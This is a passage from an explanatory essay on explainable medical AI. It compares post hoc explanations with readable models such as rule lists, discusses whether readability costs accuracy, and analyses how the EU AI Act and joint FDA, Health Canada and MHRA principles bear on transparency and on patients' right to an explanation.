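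The objection doesn't apply equally to all post hoc methods. In some networks, HiResCAM shows exactly what each cell added to the score. When a developer runs the model at different heart rates and plots the results, the curve consists of the model's own outputs. The objection is much stronger against the written rationales in the skin-cancer experiments, because the language model that wrote them had no access to the calculation it was supposed to explain.

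*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) also separates explaining a prediction from justifying it. An explanation shows why a model reached its result, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the result is right. If a heatmap correctly shows that a pneumonia prediction relied on a hospital's metal token, it explains the prediction but gives no grounds for believing it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that even when the marked features look relevant, a doctor who disagrees with the model has little reason to defer to it.

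### A model that needs no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. A doctor can't fully rely on an explanation that sometimes fails to match the model, and an explanation that always matched it could replace the black box. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model, as long as it predicts about as well.

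One of her examples, built with Benjamin Letham and others, predicts strokes from a series of if-then rules. According to Cinà and colleagues, it matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as readable as the scores doctors already use. This invented list works in a similar way:

| Rule | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| If the patient has had a stroke before | 30% |
| Otherwise, if the patient has had a mini-stroke | 20% |
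| Otherwise, if the patient is over 75 and has high blood pressure | 10% |
| Otherwise | 4% |

The doctor reads down the list and stops at the first rule that fits the patient. Software uses past cases to choose the rules and their order. The risk on each line is roughly the share of past patients stopping there who went on to have a stroke. If 200 past patients stopped at the third line and 20 of them had a stroke, the risk is about 10%.

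A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and no earlier stroke or mini-stroke gets a predicted risk of 10%. The doctor can see that cholesterol played no part and that the same patient would have got 4% at 74. A SHAP chart can't reliably show how the prediction would change with age.

People can still misinterpret a readable model. The 10% applies only to patients who matched none of the earlier rules, so it is not the risk for everyone over 75 with high blood pressure. The rules also don't show what causes strokes. A rule list could link asthma to a lower risk of complications, as the model described earlier did, but a doctor could spot that rule by reading the list, and the developer could remove it.

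People may also catch fewer errors when they can see how a model works. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, mentions an experiment in which people were less likely to notice the same obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when the model was a black box. The participants were estimating the prices of flats, so doctors might behave differently, but the result is a reason to test readable models with clinicians instead of assuming they are safer.

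### Does readability cost accuracy?

The main objection to Rudin's proposal is that readable models may predict less accurately. DARPA, the US defence research agency, asserted in 2016 that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable. If that is true in medicine, choosing the readable model could harm patients. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the risk. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium, which they continue to prescribe, works. Hatherley and colleagues disagree with London, but they cite a citizens' jury whose members were less likely to favour readability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

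The comparison with drugs is a good argument for allowing an unreadable model that has passed rigorous trials, but it doesn't show that a readable model would have done worse. It is also imperfect because an aspirin tablet is the same at every hospital, while a model may fail on images from a new scanner. Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare AI with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because someone has to know how they can go wrong.

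Whether readable models are less accurate probably depends on the data. Cinà and colleagues argue that simple models can do well when developers choose or construct the inputs carefully. Their examples are the stroke model and a small decision tree that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Two examples can't rule out a loss of accuracy elsewhere, especially when one isn't medical and the other dates from 2015.

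A short set of rules may lose little accuracy when the inputs are 22 measurements that doctors already understand. But a 320-by-320-pixel radiograph has 102,400 pixels, and no list of rules about individual pixels would be readable. Prototype networks are one attempt at a readable image model, but doctors still can't read the embeddings used to decide whether two image patches match.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model could sometimes help patients more, because doctors might use it more. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time without AI. When given a black box that is right 90% of the time, they follow its advice in half of their cases. When given a readable model that is right 85% of the time, they follow its advice in 80% of their cases. If the cases where they follow the advice are a random mix, they will be right 80% of the time with the black box and 82% with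 the readable model. If they followed both equally often, the black box would be better. A hospital would therefore have to measure how often its doctors follow each model, and whether they follow it in the right cases.

It also matters what doctors want the tool for. In an interview study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, one pathologist said that a tool for pointing out suspicious areas "doesn't have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would look at the area anyway. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares readable design, post hoc explanation and reliance on testing, and considers readable design the most promising.

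### Explanations for developers

People disagree much less about explanations for developers and auditors. Ghassemi said in the same talk that explanations can and should help catch a system's flaws and biases. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* prefers readable models when they perform as well, but calls post hoc methods crucial for auditing the black boxes already in use. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. Researchers planning a trial could also use influence scores to decide which patient characteristics to balance between the groups.

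Developers can also recover from a misleading explanation more easily than doctors can. If a heatmap seems to show that a model relies on a marker, a developer can check by erasing the marker from a thousand images and running the model again, which a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't do. Audits can still fail. In the experiments with planted cues, heatmaps gave little help to a developer who did not already suspect the cue.

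Cinà and colleagues propose less than their title suggests. They think explanation methods may not be mature enough for strict requirements, so regulators could instead let developers choose a method and require them to justify the choice. This is fairly close to Ghassemi and colleagues' advice. A regulator could satisfy most of both proposals by requiring every developer to test the model on relevant patients. Developers who also show clinicians an explanation would have to provide evidence that it shows what it appears to show, because a heatmap can mislead a radiologist just as easily when it is optional.

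### The EU's duties on developers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has detailed transparency rules for high-risk systems. Clinical software can be classed as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by an outside body, because medical devices are covered by Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III. These uses include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, pricing health insurance and prioritising emergency patients, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

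artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* has the main transparency duty. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, so this article gives patients nothing directly. According to *Article 13 transparency and provision of information to deployers*, the instructions must also describe any features of the system that provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

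These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, but decided against it.

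Some products may avoid the duties for much longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date, including new copies of the same model, is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The European Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where it will relax the duties for products, such as medical devices, whose own laws already give equal protection.

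### Can a patient demand an explanation?

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, writes that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations made with AI. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, also from 2026, states that the Act's right to an explanation does not apply to medical devices.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* mostly supports the second answer. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has made a decision about them using a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

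Ankolekar opens with a patient who asks why the computer classified a nodule in her lung as cancer. Article 86 would not give her a right to an answer, because diagnosis is not on the Annex III list and the software would normally be high-risk only as a medical device.

But a medical device can also have a use listed in Annex III, and the European Union's amending regulation expressly covers such systems. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency could be one of them. A patient it wrongly placed low in the queue could have a right to an explanation, so the imaging review's statement is slightly too broad.

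Small differences in use can decide whether a system is on the list. According to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, software that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but software that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

Few patients, if any, can use this right yet. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, but the amending regulation postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The exemption for existing systems also covers duties throughout the Act, including the duties of hospitals that use those systems. Read literally, it leaves a patient with no claim over an Annex III system already in use unless someone significantly changes the system's design on or after 2 December 2027, or the 2030 deadline for public authorities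 applies. A court might read these provisions differently.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". A clinician usually makes the final decision, so most clinical AI falls outside this rule. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that is supposed to protect patients also weakens their claim to an explanation. Patients would have a stronger claim if clinicians approved every output without considering it.

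When Article 86 does apply, the hospital has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It might tell the emergency patient that the software rated the case as less urgent because of a normal pulse and mild reported symptoms, and that a nurse confirmed the rating. The article doesn't explicitly require a score for each feature.

### American, Canadian and British guidance

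In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under the principles, as summarised in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, developers should tell users a device's purpose, performance and limitations, what data it uses and how they will monitor it. They should also describe the model or its general approach "where appropriate". The principles are not binding, but according to the review they will probably influence what companies submit for approval.

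American law excludes some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, but the exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however well it explains its results.

### No named method and no test of faithfulness

None of these rules mentions SHAP, Grad-CAM or any other explanation method, and none expressly requires a developer to prove that an explanation is faithful. A developer could probably comply with Article 13 without a heatmap by giving hospitals clear instructions, error rates and guidance on interpreting the score. If the developer includes a heatmap, a regulator could object that it leads radiologists to misinterpret the output. But the article sets no test for deciding this, such as hiding the coloured regions and measuring the change in the score, though future technical standards could add one.

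Ankolekar would judge explanations for patients by whether patients can use them. After an appointment, a patient should be able to say what the system recommended, how confident it was, what its main limitations were and what the alternatives are. This test would catch explanations that patients can't follow, such as the percentages that the public misunderstood in the cancer-risk study. But a patient could answer all four questions correctly after seeing an unfaithful heatmap, so developers would have to test faithfulness separately.
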